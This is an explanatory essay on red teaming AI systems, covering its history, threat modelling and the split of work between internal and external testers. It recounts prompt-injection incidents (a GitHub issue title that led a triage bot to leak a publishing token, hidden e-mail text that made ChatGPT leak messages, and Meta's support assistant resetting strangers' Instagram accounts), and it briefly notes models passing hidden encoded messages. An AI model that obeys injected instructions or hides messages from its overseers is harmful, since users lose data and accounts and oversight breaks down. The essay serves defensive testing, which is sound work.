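# Red teaming of AI systems: how internal teams and outside attackers find exploitable flaws together

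## What red teaming is and why AI developers adopted it

In red teaming, people, or AI systems working on their behalf, test a system by playing the attacker and trying to make it fail. The group that does this is called a red team. Armies used the method first, computer-security specialists then adopted it, and AI developers now use it as one of their main ways of looking for dangerous flaws. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) describes it as an organised search for weaknesses in a plan, an institution or a technology, often by a dedicated team that tries to adopt "an attacker's mindset and methods".

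In red teaming, a vulnerability is a flaw that could let someone make the system do what it should not. An exploit is a working method of using one or more vulnerabilities to cause harm. A threat model is a description of who might attack, what they want, and what they know and can do. Safeguards are the developer's measures against misuse or hijacking, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans.

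Language models are vulnerable to two attacks that older software did not face in this form. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and types an input that makes the model give help it is meant to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker who is usually not the user hides instructions in content the model reads, such as an e-mail or a web page, and the model follows them against the user's wishes.

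An internal red team consists of the developer's own employees, who can see its code, designs and past failures. An external team may consist of contracted experts, a specialist firm, a government institute or members of the public, and its access to this information varies widely.

### From war games to language models

The idea of red teaming is older than the name. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) cites the author Micah Zenko in tracing it to the Devil's Advocate, whom the Catholic Church appointed from the thirteenth century to challenge nominees for sainthood. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) starts with Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. Gillespie and colleagues trace the colour to the Soviet Union instead.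 By the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the US military was using "red team" as a formal term for the people who modelled Soviet behaviour. In the Pentagon's Vietnam war games of that decade, the red side at times contained separate teams for China, North Vietnam, the Viet Cong and the Soviet Union, and the organisers chose players for their knowledge of the party they represented.

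The National Security Agency (NSA) brought red teaming to computers in the 1980s, when independent evaluators began to simulate attacks on classified systems. In June 1997, the NSA acted as the red team in a five-day Defense Department exercise that included mock cyberattacks. In the same decade, organisations hired "tiger teams" to do similar work. According to Majumdar and colleagues, security red teams expanded after the attacks of September 11, 2001, from isolated technical probing to physical entry and tricking staff, reasoning that a real intruder would use whatever worked.

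Red teaming came late to AI. In 2018 a group of researchers concerned with malicious uses of AI urged the field to adopt best practices from computer security, and named extensive red teaming as a clear candidate. Two years later Brundage and colleagues formally recommended that organisations developing AI run red team exercises and share their tools and methods. They wanted these exercises to build trust as well as find flaws. Outsiders had no good way to check a developer's assurance that its system was safe, and evidence that a competent team had attacked the system would give them at least some reason to believe it. Brundage and colleagues also saw that the work needed both insiders and outsiders. AI systems differ so much in their properties and risks that in-house specialists are worth having, but people who did not build a system may find it easier to think like an attacker.

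*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) reported that AI red teams were still mostly inside large industry and government laboratories, with some similar work in universities and consultancies. Majumdar and colleagues recall that when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" unless they had a military or security background. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Later that year, over 2,000 volunteers attacked leading language models at DEF CON, a hacker conference.

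Safety was only part of the reason AI developers adopted red teaming. Gillespie and colleagues point out that business customers wanted chatbots that behaved consistently, so the first company to offer one stood to win the market. They add that red teaming also reassured the public, regulators and investors. Some critics suspected that it mainly provided reassurance.

The US government adopted the term in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's cooperation. This is close to the 2020 wording, but the list of flaws is longer and includes discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour.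 The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also noted that red teaming under the order often uses adversarial methods but does not have to, whereas most security definitions are based on imitating an attacker.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, as he reported to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). On June 2, 2026, he signed Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. Under that order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government asks companies to let it examine new models for 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, focusing on what the models can do in cyber operations. Participation is voluntary, and the Service's analysts warn of gaps in coverage if major developers decline. In July 2025, after the 2023 order had been revoked,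 Majumdar and colleagues were still using a working definition of red teaming worded almost the same as the order's.

### Benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

Suppose a company lets its customer-support chatbot reset passwords. The company could test the chatbot in several ways, but each would miss something different.

A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs. For example, a company might run 1,000 past support requests through its chatbot and report that it handled 96% correctly. This score makes it easy to compare versions of the chatbot. A red team would start with an attacker and a goal, such as a thief who wants to get into someone else's account. It would choose each input based on what the last attempt revealed, changing its approach after every refusal.

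A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system. A tester might discover, for example, that a chatbot's server runs outdated software with a known hole. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* distinguishes penetration testing from red teaming by where each starts. Penetration testers look for vulnerabilities in a computer system, while red teamers model an adversary and map the vulnerabilities from that adversary's side. A thief, for instance, doesn't need to touch the server if he can talk the chatbot into sending a password reset link to his own address. In practice the two overlap, since a security red team will use a penetration tester's techniques when they serve the goal.

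An audit compares an organisation's conduct with a standard. An auditor would check whether the company requires customers' identities to be confirmed before their passwords are reset, and whether the records show that staff and software followed that rule. The company could pass the audit and still have accounts stolen if the rule accepts a form of confirmation that a thief can fake. Brundage and colleagues suggested that auditors could also examine the quality of a developer's red teaming. This is a good use of auditors because they can establish who attacked the system and what happened to the findings without attacking anything themselves.

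Majumdar and colleagues think even this picture of red teaming is too narrow. They argue that the practice began as critical thinking about plans, and that a team that only attacks finished products starts too late. Their red team would have joined the first meeting and asked whether a chatbot should be able to reset passwords at all. They have a point, because a dangerous permission is easiest to remove before anyone has built on it. But most of what developers now call red teaming is attacking something that already exists, and the term's vagueness causes trouble mainly when a developer claims to have done red teaming.

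### The model and the system around it

An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is the model and everything around it, including the developer's standing instructions, the filters, the databases and search tools the model can use, the accounts it can log in to, and the people who supervise it. A model in a bare chat window can only produce text, but when the same model handles support requests with access to customer records, a bad output can lead to a stolen account.

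Testing only the model therefore misses some flaws. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET (2025), give the example of an app that passes data between a language model and other online services, such as a search engine or a weather service. A red team that attacks only the language model will miss failures that arise between the parts. The researchers also point out that how much a model helps a hacker depends on the hacker's skill, how he uses the model, and the network he is attacking, and that a tester cannot learn about that network by prompting the model. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) concludes that AI red teaming should count as a specialised branch of cyber red teaming, so that testers also examine the components that contain no AI.

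The coding tool Cline shows how flaws can arise between a system's parts. Its maintainers used an AI bot to sort reports filed on the project's public GitHub page. According to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), an attacker put an instruction in the title of one report and the bot followed it as a command, which gave the attacker a token, a digital key for publishing new versions of Cline. Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), written for Cline, reports that at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, 2026, an unauthorised party used a stolen token to publish a version whose only addition was a script that installed a separate AI agent, OpenClaw, on the user's computer. The package was downloaded about 4,000 times in the eight hours before it was removed.

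By testing the model alone, a tester could discover that it treats a bug report's title as an instruction. But if the bot had had no access to anything valuable, this flaw would have caused little worse than a mislabelled bug report. The damage depended on the system around the model, which connected a public text box to a key that thousands of installations relied on.

Testing only the complete system can miss flaws in the model. A filter may catch every bad answer the model produces, and the flaw then surfaces when another team reuses the model without the filter. Developers therefore need to test both the model on its own and the complete system.

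### Typical inputs and worst inputs

An ordinary test draws a sample. The tester collects inputs of the kind users send, runs them and counts the failures, which is the right way to learn how the system behaves on an average day. It is a poor way to learn about rare failures. Suppose a chatbot fails badly on 1 in every 100,000 ordinary inputs. The chance that a random test of 1,000 items contains at least one such failure is

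1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1%. In 99 tests out of 100 the developer would see a clean sheet. If people then use the chatbot 10 million times a day, the failure will occur about 100 times a day (10,000,000 ÷ 100,000). For a 95% chance of seeing it even once, the developer would need a test of roughly 300,000 items.

A test that size is possible when a machine can score the answers. But the calculation assumes that inputs arrive at random, whereas an attacker chooses which ones to send. Once he finds an input that triggers the failure, he can send it as often as he likes, and if the model's answers vary between tries, he can try again. The figure of 1 in 100,000 therefore doesn't measure his chance of success. His input may also be one that no ordinary user would ever send, in which case even a very large sample of normal traffic will not contain it.

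Zvika Babo, a researcher at the security firm Radware, found an input of that kind in 2025. ChatGPT had gained the ability to connect to services such as Gmail and Google Drive, and Radware had already shown that a single e-mail with hidden text could make it leak a user's messages by attaching them to a web address. OpenAI responded by stopping ChatGPT from altering web addresses. Babo then devised an e-mail that supplied a set of finished addresses, which ChatGPT could use to spell out the stolen data without altering them. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that he notified OpenAI in September and that the company fixed the flaw in mid-December. This demonstration shows how an attacker's search can find a flaw that a sample of real e-mails would miss. Babo studied the safeguard, worked out what it assumed, and built an input for which the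 assumption failed.

CSET stresses that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. A team that finds nothing may only have been less persistent than the next attacker. A successful attack also does not show how often ordinary users will run into problems, so the developer still needs a random sample to estimate that.

### Why wider deployment raises the stakes

In March 2026 Meta introduced an AI support assistant that could resolve account problems. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, reported that word spread on the messaging service Telegram on May 31 that the assistant would add a new e-mail address to an existing Instagram account as part of its normal password reset. Attackers posed as owners who had lost access and used a VPN, which disguises a computer's location, to get past location checks. They took over accounts including the dormant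 Obama White House account and that of the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, and advertised stolen account names for sale. *Hackers Gained Access to Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI* (Cawley, 2026) puts the total at tens of thousands of accounts, a press figure best treated as rough. A Meta spokesman said on the Monday that the company had fixed the problem. The next day more users reported losing their accounts, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked.

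The attacker asked for the same help as people who really have lost access to an account, so a benchmark of genuine support requests might well have scored the assistant's compliance as a success. Complying was wrong only because the account belonged to someone else. A red team trying to take over a stranger's account would have had good reason to test the reset process early, though that is easier to see in hindsight.

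The assistant's gullible answer led to a loss because it had permission to change accounts. Developers keep granting such permissions because an assistant that can act is more useful than one that can only advise. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by using tools, often has these permissions and also reads material from strangers, which is a second exposure. Cline's bot read whatever the public filed, and ChatGPT with a mailbox attached reads whatever anyone sends to that address. The attacker needs no account on the product and no contact with the user, who may only be asking for a summary of the morning's mail.

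Companies now embed generative AI in office software, search engines and social media, and many of these products run on the same few models, so a flaw in one model can affect many products. If ten products, each with 10 million uses a day, share a model with the failure described above, the expected number of failures rises from 100 to 1,000 a day, assuming similar traffic and no safeguard that intervenes. An attacker who finds a jailbreak through one product can also try it on the other nine with little extra effort. Some of those attempts will fail because each product has its own filters and permissions. Some flaws are also specific to one product, as Meta's faulty reset process was. Repairs are divided between the model's developer, which alone can retrain the model, and the company that built the product, which alone can remove excessive permissions.

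## Deciding what to attack and who attacks it

A red team can try only a small share of the attacks a system might face, so somebody has to choose which ones to try. Security engineers choose through threat modelling, in which they list what needs protecting, name the attackers and their means, define success, rank the targets and assign people to them. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) suggests pairing each area of testing with the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?"

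A hypothetical developer has built an office assistant on its own language model and is about to sell it to businesses, the largest of which has 5,000 employees. The assistant reads an employee's e-mail and her company's shared files and can send messages from her account. She might ask it to summarise the morning's mail, find last year's contract with a supplier and write to the supplier about renewing it.

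### What needs protecting

A planner who first lists what is worth protecting can work backwards from each item and ask how somebody might reach it. A collection of known attacks, such as jailbreaks posted online, is a weaker starting point because it covers only what earlier attackers thought of and doesn't show which successes would matter.

The office assistant can reach mail and shared files that contain salaries, contracts and password reset links. It can also act in an employee's name, so a thief could make money without reading any files by having it send a message from the finance director's account telling a clerk to pay an invoice. The list of what to protect should also include people who have never used the assistant, because they may receive scams it helps someone write. The log of the assistant's actions belongs on the list too, because without it the company couldn't work out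 what a thief had taken.

A developer can take some items off the list before testing by disabling the features they depend on. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a product that browses the web, runs code and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI launched it with ChatGPT's memory feature switched off, because an attacker might have used a prompt injection to steal data from memory. The developer of the office assistant could similarly withhold permission to send mail outside the company. Customers would lose a useful feature, but the red team would have one less route to test.

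### Three attackers

The malicious user has signed up through his own one-man company. He wants the assistant to write messages that will persuade pensioners to hand over their savings, which it should refuse to do. He tries to jailbreak it, and because he sees every reply, he can keep rewording his request until somebody bans him.

The stranger has no account. He knows an employee's address and sends her an e-mail containing a prompt injection, in this case a hidden instruction to forward her recent messages to him. When she asks for a summary of her mail, the assistant reads the instruction along with her other mail. The stranger learns nothing unless the stolen messages arrive, but each attempt takes almost no effort and he can write to everyone in the company.

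The dishonest employee works for the customer and wants to know what his colleagues earn. He can't open the payroll file, but a colleague in human resources can, and so can her AI assistant. He knows the file's name and which shared folders she uses, so he puts a document in one of them with an instruction for the assistant to read. This is a prompt injection, like the stranger's, but it comes from inside the company, so a filter that screens outside mail may let it through.

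OpenAI listed three product risks for ChatGPT agent: prompt injections, mistakes by the agent, and users who ask for harmful tasks. A developer that borrowed this list for an office assistant could easily overlook an attack by a dishonest employee. That attack depends on colleagues sharing some files and keeping others private. Because this risk comes more from how offices work than from the language model, two products that run on the same model can need different threat models.

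### What counts as success

Each test needs a precise definition of success, because two testers told to "see whether the assistant leaks data" could disagree about what they had found. For the stranger, the developer could put a fake customer list in a test mailbox and count a success if, within 20 e-mails, any part of the list reaches an outside address without the employee's approval. If the assistant obeys the hidden instruction but a filter stops the message, the testers have found a vulnerability but no exploit. They should still record it, since the next attacker may get past the filter. For the dishonest employee, success could mean learning one planted salary from a file he has no right to open.

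The malicious user is harder to define. Deciding whether a message is deceptive enough to count as a scam takes judgement, so the developer needs examples of messages that count and messages that don't before testing starts. Ahmad and colleagues say that a key challenge after a campaign is deciding whether existing policies cover each output and, if so, whether the output violates them. Sometimes no policy applies, and the developer has to write one or change what it wants the model to do.

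OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) set an exact criterion for success. It invited researchers to find a single jailbreak prompt that would make ChatGPT agent answer all ten of its biological and chemical safety questions, which left little room to dispute whether an attack had succeeded. But a jailbreak that reliably unlocked only one dangerous answer would not meet the criterion, even though a developer would still want to know about it.

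The developer should also decide in advance which successful attacks would delay the release. People who decide this after seeing the results, with a launch date approaching, have a strong incentive to judge them tolerable. Ahmad and colleagues go further and say that red teaming needs thresholds set by someone outside the developer.

### Ranking the targets

Rough numbers help here, even invented ones. Suppose the stranger writes to all 5,000 employees and his instruction works on 1 assistant in 200. He gets into 5,000 ÷ 200 = 25 mailboxes. The dishonest employee's document reaches only 40 colleagues' assistants. If each has the same 1-in-200 chance of obeying, independently of the others, his chance of at least one theft is

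1 − (199/200)^40 ≈ 0.18,

or 18%. If documents from colleagues get past the filter more easily and 1 attempt in 20 works, the chance rises to 1 − (19/20)^40 ≈ 0.87. One success could also expose the whole company's payroll, which may be worse than the loss of 25 ordinary mailboxes. So the order of the two attackers depends on how much the filter trusts internal documents. Nobody has measured that yet, and an internal tester could probably get a first answer in a day.

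The assistant may be more vulnerable than the guess of 1 in 200 implies. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent's visual browser against attacks that tried to make it fetch sensitive information and leak it, and the model resisted 67% of them. When the information was already in the conversation, it resisted 78%. The tests excluded the product's filters and confirmation steps, so the finished product should do better, but the results suggest that a planner can't treat prompt injection as a remote possibility.

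The risk from a malicious user depends on how much the assistant adds to what he could do without it. A swindler who can write good scams himself, or get them from another chatbot, gains little from a jailbreak. Ahmad and colleagues ask whether a model changes the speed, accuracy, cost or expertise that a harmful task requires. On that basis, the malicious user probably ranks third for the office assistant. He would rank much higher for a model that could help with a biological weapon, because lack of expertise is one of the main obstacles to making one.

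The ranking therefore changes with the product. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's capacity to act on its own and seek power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias in how the model depicted people. According to Ahmad and colleagues, developers can base the choice on where they expect new capabilities, what has gone wrong before, and how people will use the system. The resulting ranking is still a guess, so a sensible plan leaves some testing time free for attacks that nobody thought to rank.

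### What insiders know and what they overlook

Internal testers can read the code, so they might notice that the office assistant asks for approval before it sends an e-mail but not before it sends a calendar invitation, which can carry text just as well. An outsider might need days of probing to discover that, or might never discover it. Insiders also have the system months before anyone else, and they can attack a repair the same day an engineer writes it. Ahmad and colleagues add that an internal team may be the only practical choice where legal or intellectual-property concerns keep outsiders away.

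Internal teams also know how earlier versions behaved. ChatGPT agent scored 67% on resisting data theft, down from the 75% that OpenAI reports for Operator, its earlier browsing agent, running on the o3 model. An outsider who received only the new product could have found the weakness but would not have known that it was worse than before.

Insiders can miss flaws because they share assumptions with the people who built the system. An insider who had worked on the web-address fix that Babo bypassed might have confirmed that ChatGPT no longer altered addresses and stopped there, without asking whether a thief needed to alter them.

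Loyalty and deadlines can also influence internal testers. Reporting a serious flaw a week before launch means asking colleagues, and perhaps the tester's own manager, to miss a date they have promised to customers. Even without lying, the tester may rate the flaw "medium" or spend the last week on something less likely to cause trouble. It is hard to know how often this happens, because a tester who cuts a search short leaves no record of what he would have found. Ahmad and colleagues list reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest" among the benefits of using outsiders.

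### Who sets the agenda

At OpenAI, internal teams usually set the first testing priorities based on what they know of a model's capabilities, and external testers later refine or expand them, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). This order is reasonable because nobody outside the company has seen the early test results at the start, and outside experts with limited time shouldn't use much of it learning what the product does.

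Ahmad and colleagues describe several cases in which red teaming revealed something new. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. Testers of DALL-E found that they could get sexually explicit images by asking for things that merely looked like what they wanted, a trick the paper calls visual synonyms. After red teaming showed that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, OpenAI studied whether one model could pass hidden messages to another.

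These are good examples, but they come from the company whose method they support, and Ahmad and colleagues don't count how many flaws each group found. If insiders write the list first, outsiders start with the insiders' blind spots, and a polite expert may never look beyond the list. OpenAI addresses this by giving open-ended instructions when it is looking for new risks, but it sets fixed topics and threat models when it wants structured results. A developer could also ask a few outsiders to write their own ranking before they see the internal one. For the office assistant, someone who has worked in a payroll department might well rank the dishonest employee first.

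### Four kinds of outsider

Brundage and colleagues claim that people who did not build a system find it easier to think like an attacker. This is plausible, since nobody has told them what cannot happen, but they may still lack the skill, the time or the right version of the system. Domain experts, specialist firms, government institutes and crowds differ a good deal in these respects. All four groups helped test ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025.

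OpenAI concentrated its human red teaming of ChatGPT agent on two dangers, biological misuse and prompt injection. It had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied its stricter biological safeguards as a precaution. Testing for biological misuse required domain experts, so OpenAI invited seven people with backgrounds in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only model, a version with some or all of its refusals removed. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. They also noticed mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

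Making that last observation takes a domain expert, because a tester without laboratory experience would have seen fluent instructions and not known whether they worked. Two virologists from SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, had six and ten years of experience with dangerous human viruses. After about ten hours of red teaming, they reported that the agent could handle background, experimental design and practical help in a single exchange, which earlier models managed less well. Experts from another organisation, Signature Science, tested whether the model could help design new biological threats and found that it gave no significant help beyond existing resources.

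But the seven people spent only three to five hours each, or 21 to 35 hours in all, and someone who seriously meant to build a weapon would spend longer. Outside experts also depend on the developer for a working system. During SecureBio's tests, the agent apparently changed and began to answer after one short burst of reasoning instead of a long chain of searches. Its scores on two sets of questions fell below those of the older o3. An employee could have asked the engineers what had happened and run the questions again. Ahmad and colleagues also point out that as models improve, fewer people will know enough to judge them.

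Knowing biology is also different from knowing how to defeat a safeguard. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI gave 16 researchers with PhDs 40 hours to test the agent. The site describes them as security researchers and says they found seven universal exploits. That is a lot for a product with several layers of protection, and it suggests that the safeguards needed testing, but it doesn't show how many exploits remained. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical commentary on the launch, says that because OpenAI fixed the flaws its red teamers had found, it was unclear how hard it would be to find others.

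OpenAI used several specialist cybersecurity firms to attack its agent in parallel with the internal team, looking for prompt injections that could extract data. A firm that has attacked similar products for other clients will recognise common weaknesses quickly, and it can put several people on the job for weeks. But the client pays the firm and usually sets the scope, and a firm that hopes for another contract has some reason to be agreeable. OpenAI didn't publish the attacks or the resulting fixes, to avoid giving future attackers a guide. That is understandable, but it means outsiders can't judge how good the firms' work was.

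Government institutes have no product to sell or contract to renew. AI Lab Watch lists the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and the research organisation FAR.AI among the external red teamers of ChatGPT agent. A government institute can also consult officials who know what real attackers have tried, which makes it particularly useful for testing risks from weapons and cyberattacks. It has much less reason to test whether an office assistant reveals a salary. It also needs the developer's cooperation, and its access varies between arrangements.

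A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws, so a developer can attract a large and varied group of testers without hiring them. OpenAI opened its bounty for ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025, the day it published the system card. The model was already in use by then, and Ahmad and colleagues list this as the drawback of testing a released system, because users encounter the flaws before testers report them. OpenAI limited applications to people with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk.

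A crowd also tends to look for flaws that are easy to find. Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, asked 62 students to attack OpenMRS, a medical-records system used around the world. The students found 185 flaws, but 100 of these were cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code that runs in another user's browser. They found all 100 within a short period. These flaws were serious and worth fixing, but a developer that only counted reports would have thought it had searched the whole system, when more than half of the findings were of one type. Somebody also has to check the reports, which three researchers did in this study.

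### Do two kinds of search find different flaws?

If insiders and outsiders see different things, their lists of flaws should overlap very little. Researchers have checked something close to this in ordinary software by searching the same programs from inside, through the source code, and from outside, by attacking them as they run.

Finifter and Wagner, in *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (2011), used nine versions of the same small website, where members take a personality test and look for people to contact. Nine professional teams had built them in a programming contest, with 30 hours each. Finifter read the code of all nine in random order, spending between about an hour and a half and four and a quarter hours on each, and confirmed every flaw by writing a working attack. The researchers also ran an automated tool that attacked the websites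 without seeing the code, and checked its findings by hand. Finifter's reading turned up 71 flaws and the tool 39, of which 19 were the same. Together they found

71 + 39 − 19 = 91.

A developer that relied only on the code review would have missed 20 of the 91 flaws (22%), and one that relied only on the tool would have missed 52 (57%). Both searches found 19 of the flaws, but 18 of those were in a single program that had no protection against cross-site scripting. In the other eight programs, the two searches had only 1 flaw in common out of 58.

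The 20 flaws that Finifter missed suggest why a second search helps. In eight cases he had found a similar flaw elsewhere in the same program, so he had the skill to find these but overlooked them. Another eight were in framework code, the ready-made components that programmers borrow, which he had not reviewed. The tool covered that code because it attacked the website as a whole. Skipping borrowed code saves time, and everyone on an internal team may come to make the same choice. The last four flaws may have been beyond his ability to find. Finifter found all the application-wide flaws, such as insecure storage of passwords, by reading the code, while the tool found none of them.

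Austin's thesis, *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems* (2011), which incorporates a paper he wrote with Laurie Williams, compared four methods on two medical-records systems, OpenEMR and Tolven eCHR. A scanner read the source code, an automated tool attacked from outside, testers attacked by hand, following their instincts, and other researchers ran 137 prepared tests. Austin removed the false alarms, which left 1,371 flaws found by the code scanner. The testers who followed their instincts found only 5 of these, the automated attack tool 5 and the prepared tests 6.

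The prepared tests found 100 flaws in all, about two-thirds of which were failures to properly record what users did. The code scanner found none of those failures, because a missing record shows up only when someone uses the whole system and then looks for the entry. A 2013 follow-up, *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, added a third medical system and described what the methods found as "largely orthogonal", meaning that a flaw found by one was rarely found by another.

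Elder and colleagues repeated Austin's comparison on OpenMRS, which has almost 4 million lines of code, and again found little overlap between the methods. Of the 1,033 flaws, about 30 were found by more than one method, and only one was found by all four. The code scanners found 823 flaws, far more than any other method, but the students attacking by hand found more of the severe flaws, 165 against 142. A manager who chose a method by its total alone would therefore have kept the scanners and dropped the method that found more of the severe flaws.

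The totals are uncertain. Elder and colleagues suspect that Austin counted each alert from the automated attack tool as a separate flaw. In their own study, such tools produced about 34 alerts for every real flaw, because one mistake can affect dozens of pages. The small overlap looks more reliable than the individual counts because it appears in all of these studies, but its size must depend partly on the counting rules.

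This is strong evidence for searching in more than one way, but weaker evidence for employing two kinds of people. None of the searchers worked for the companies that had built the software, so the studies can't show how loyalty or a deadline affects an internal team. Finifter and Wagner's outside attacker was an automated tool, so their study can't compare an outsider's outlook with an insider's. Even two tools of the same kind can find mostly different flaws. Elder and colleagues' main code scanners found 598 and 235 flaws, with only 10 in common. If any second search finds that many new flaws, a developer might do nearly as well by adding another internal team with different habits.

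One incident in Austin's thesis does favour newcomers. Two students who analysed Tolven for a university class found several flaws that all four of his methods had missed, including a way to inject code through five input fields. They combined several tools with manual attacks, so their success may be due as much to the mix of methods as to their being newcomers.

### How far this applies to AI

Much of the office assistant is ordinary software. A reviewer can read the code that programmers wrote to fetch mail, check permissions and keep the log. The studies apply fairly directly to these parts and suggest that the developer should have one person read the code and another attack the running product.

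Nobody can review the model the way a person reviews source code. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, and none of them can be read as a rule to obey instructions in an e-mail. Insiders and outsiders both learn about it mostly by trying inputs and looking at the outputs. An insider still knows how the developer trained the model and which attacks worked last year, but he can't spot a flaw by reading the model, as Finifter spotted insecure password storage by reading code. Two teams that both work by trial and error might therefore find more of the same flaws than a code reader and an attack tool do. They might also find fewer of the same flaws, since the number of possible inputs is enormous, and the software studies don't show which is more likely.

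Flaws are also harder to count in an AI model than in a website. A website flaw usually sits in a particular place, where an engineer can fix it. If two testers jailbreak a model with differently worded stories, they may have found one weakness or two, and there is no settled rule for deciding which. So it would be a mistake to expect the figures from these studies, such as an external team adding 22% to an internal team's findings, to hold for AI models. But it is probably still true that one search misses many flaws and that a different kind of search will find some of them. A small overlap between the two teams' findings also suggests that both may have missed many flaws, and statisticians have ways of estimating how many.

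### Assigning the work

For the office assistant, an attack through a stranger's e-mail is worth assigning to two teams. Internal testers can trace every route by which the assistant could send data out of the company, including calendar invitations. At the same time, a specialist firm can attack the finished product without seeing the internal team's list of routes, so that it doesn't inherit their assumptions. When both have finished, they should compare results and use any serious flaw that only one team found to identify gaps in the other's testing.

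Internal testers are also suited to playing the dishonest employee, since they know which permission checks exist. They should have help from the customer's security staff, who are outsiders to the developer but know how the customer's employees actually share files. For the malicious user, a fraud investigator can judge which scam messages would fool people, and a bounty can keep people looking for jailbreaks after release.

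Ahmad and colleagues warn that their form of red teaming takes so much time and money that smaller organisations may not be able to do it at scale. A small developer that can pay for only one outside team should probably assign it to the highest-ranked target. Spreading the same hours over the whole list would give each target only a shallow look, which the developer's own staff can already provide.

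The assignments below extend the same reasoning to AI systems in general. They are starting points, and a developer with an unusual product should expect to change them.

| Task | Who should lead | Why | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing what the system can read, change and send | Internal team | It can read the code and the permission settings | It may skip borrowed components |
| Attacking early versions and new repairs | Internal team | It has access first and can retest within hours | Launch dates, and loyalty to colleagues |
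| Finding hidden instructions that steal data | Specialist firm, in parallel with the internal team | It has attacked similar products before | A scope that the client has drawn too narrowly |
| Judging whether an answer would help in a real laboratory | Domain experts | They can tell a working method from a fluent mistake | Too few hours, and versions that change during the test |
| Testing for help with weapons or major cyberattacks | Government institute, with domain experts | It has no product to sell and can consult officials who follow real attackers | Little interest in everyday harms |
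| Searching for universal jailbreaks after release | Bug bounty | Many people try many different ideas | Duplicate reports, and crowding around easy flaws |
| Testing misuse by a customer's own staff | Internal team, with the customer's security staff | One knows the permissions and the other knows the office | Neither may want to suspect colleagues |
| Challenging the list of targets itself | Outsiders who have not yet seen it | They have not absorbed the developer's assumptions | Suggestions that do not fit the product |

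## How much inside knowledge to give the attackers

The specialist firm that attacks the office assistant could start with only a customer's login. The developer could also give the firm the filter's scores, a copy of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or the source code. Extra access takes work to arrange and puts secrets at risk, so the developer needs some idea of how much each kind would help the firm find flaws.

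### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines four main kinds of access. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and see outputs. That is enough to run a fixed set of test questions, write attacks by hand, or have a program vary an input and keep whatever works. A tester could send e-mails containing hidden instructions to a test mailbox and watch what the office assistant does. But if an attack failed, they couldn't tell whether the model had ignored the hidden instruction or a filter had blocked it.

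Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word or a filter's score for how suspicious a message looks. The tester can then run a score-guided search, changing the input a little at a time and keeping the changes that move the score in the desired direction.

A tester with white-box access can read the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and its activations, the values it calculates while processing an input. The tester can also compute gradients, which show how a small change in any part of the input would affect the result, and use them to guide the search for attacks. White-box access also permits fine-tuning, or further training on new examples. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on a small number of examples can bring back abilities that a developer had trained the model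 to withhold.

Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and runs the system, such as source code, design documents, training data and the results of internal tests. An outside tester who has the office assistant's code can spot the unapproved calendar invitations as quickly as an insider. If he also reads the internal test results, he can focus on attacks that nobody has tried. This access can accompany any of the other kinds, but it isn't enough on its own because a tester needs to query the system to confirm that a suspected flaw can be exploited.

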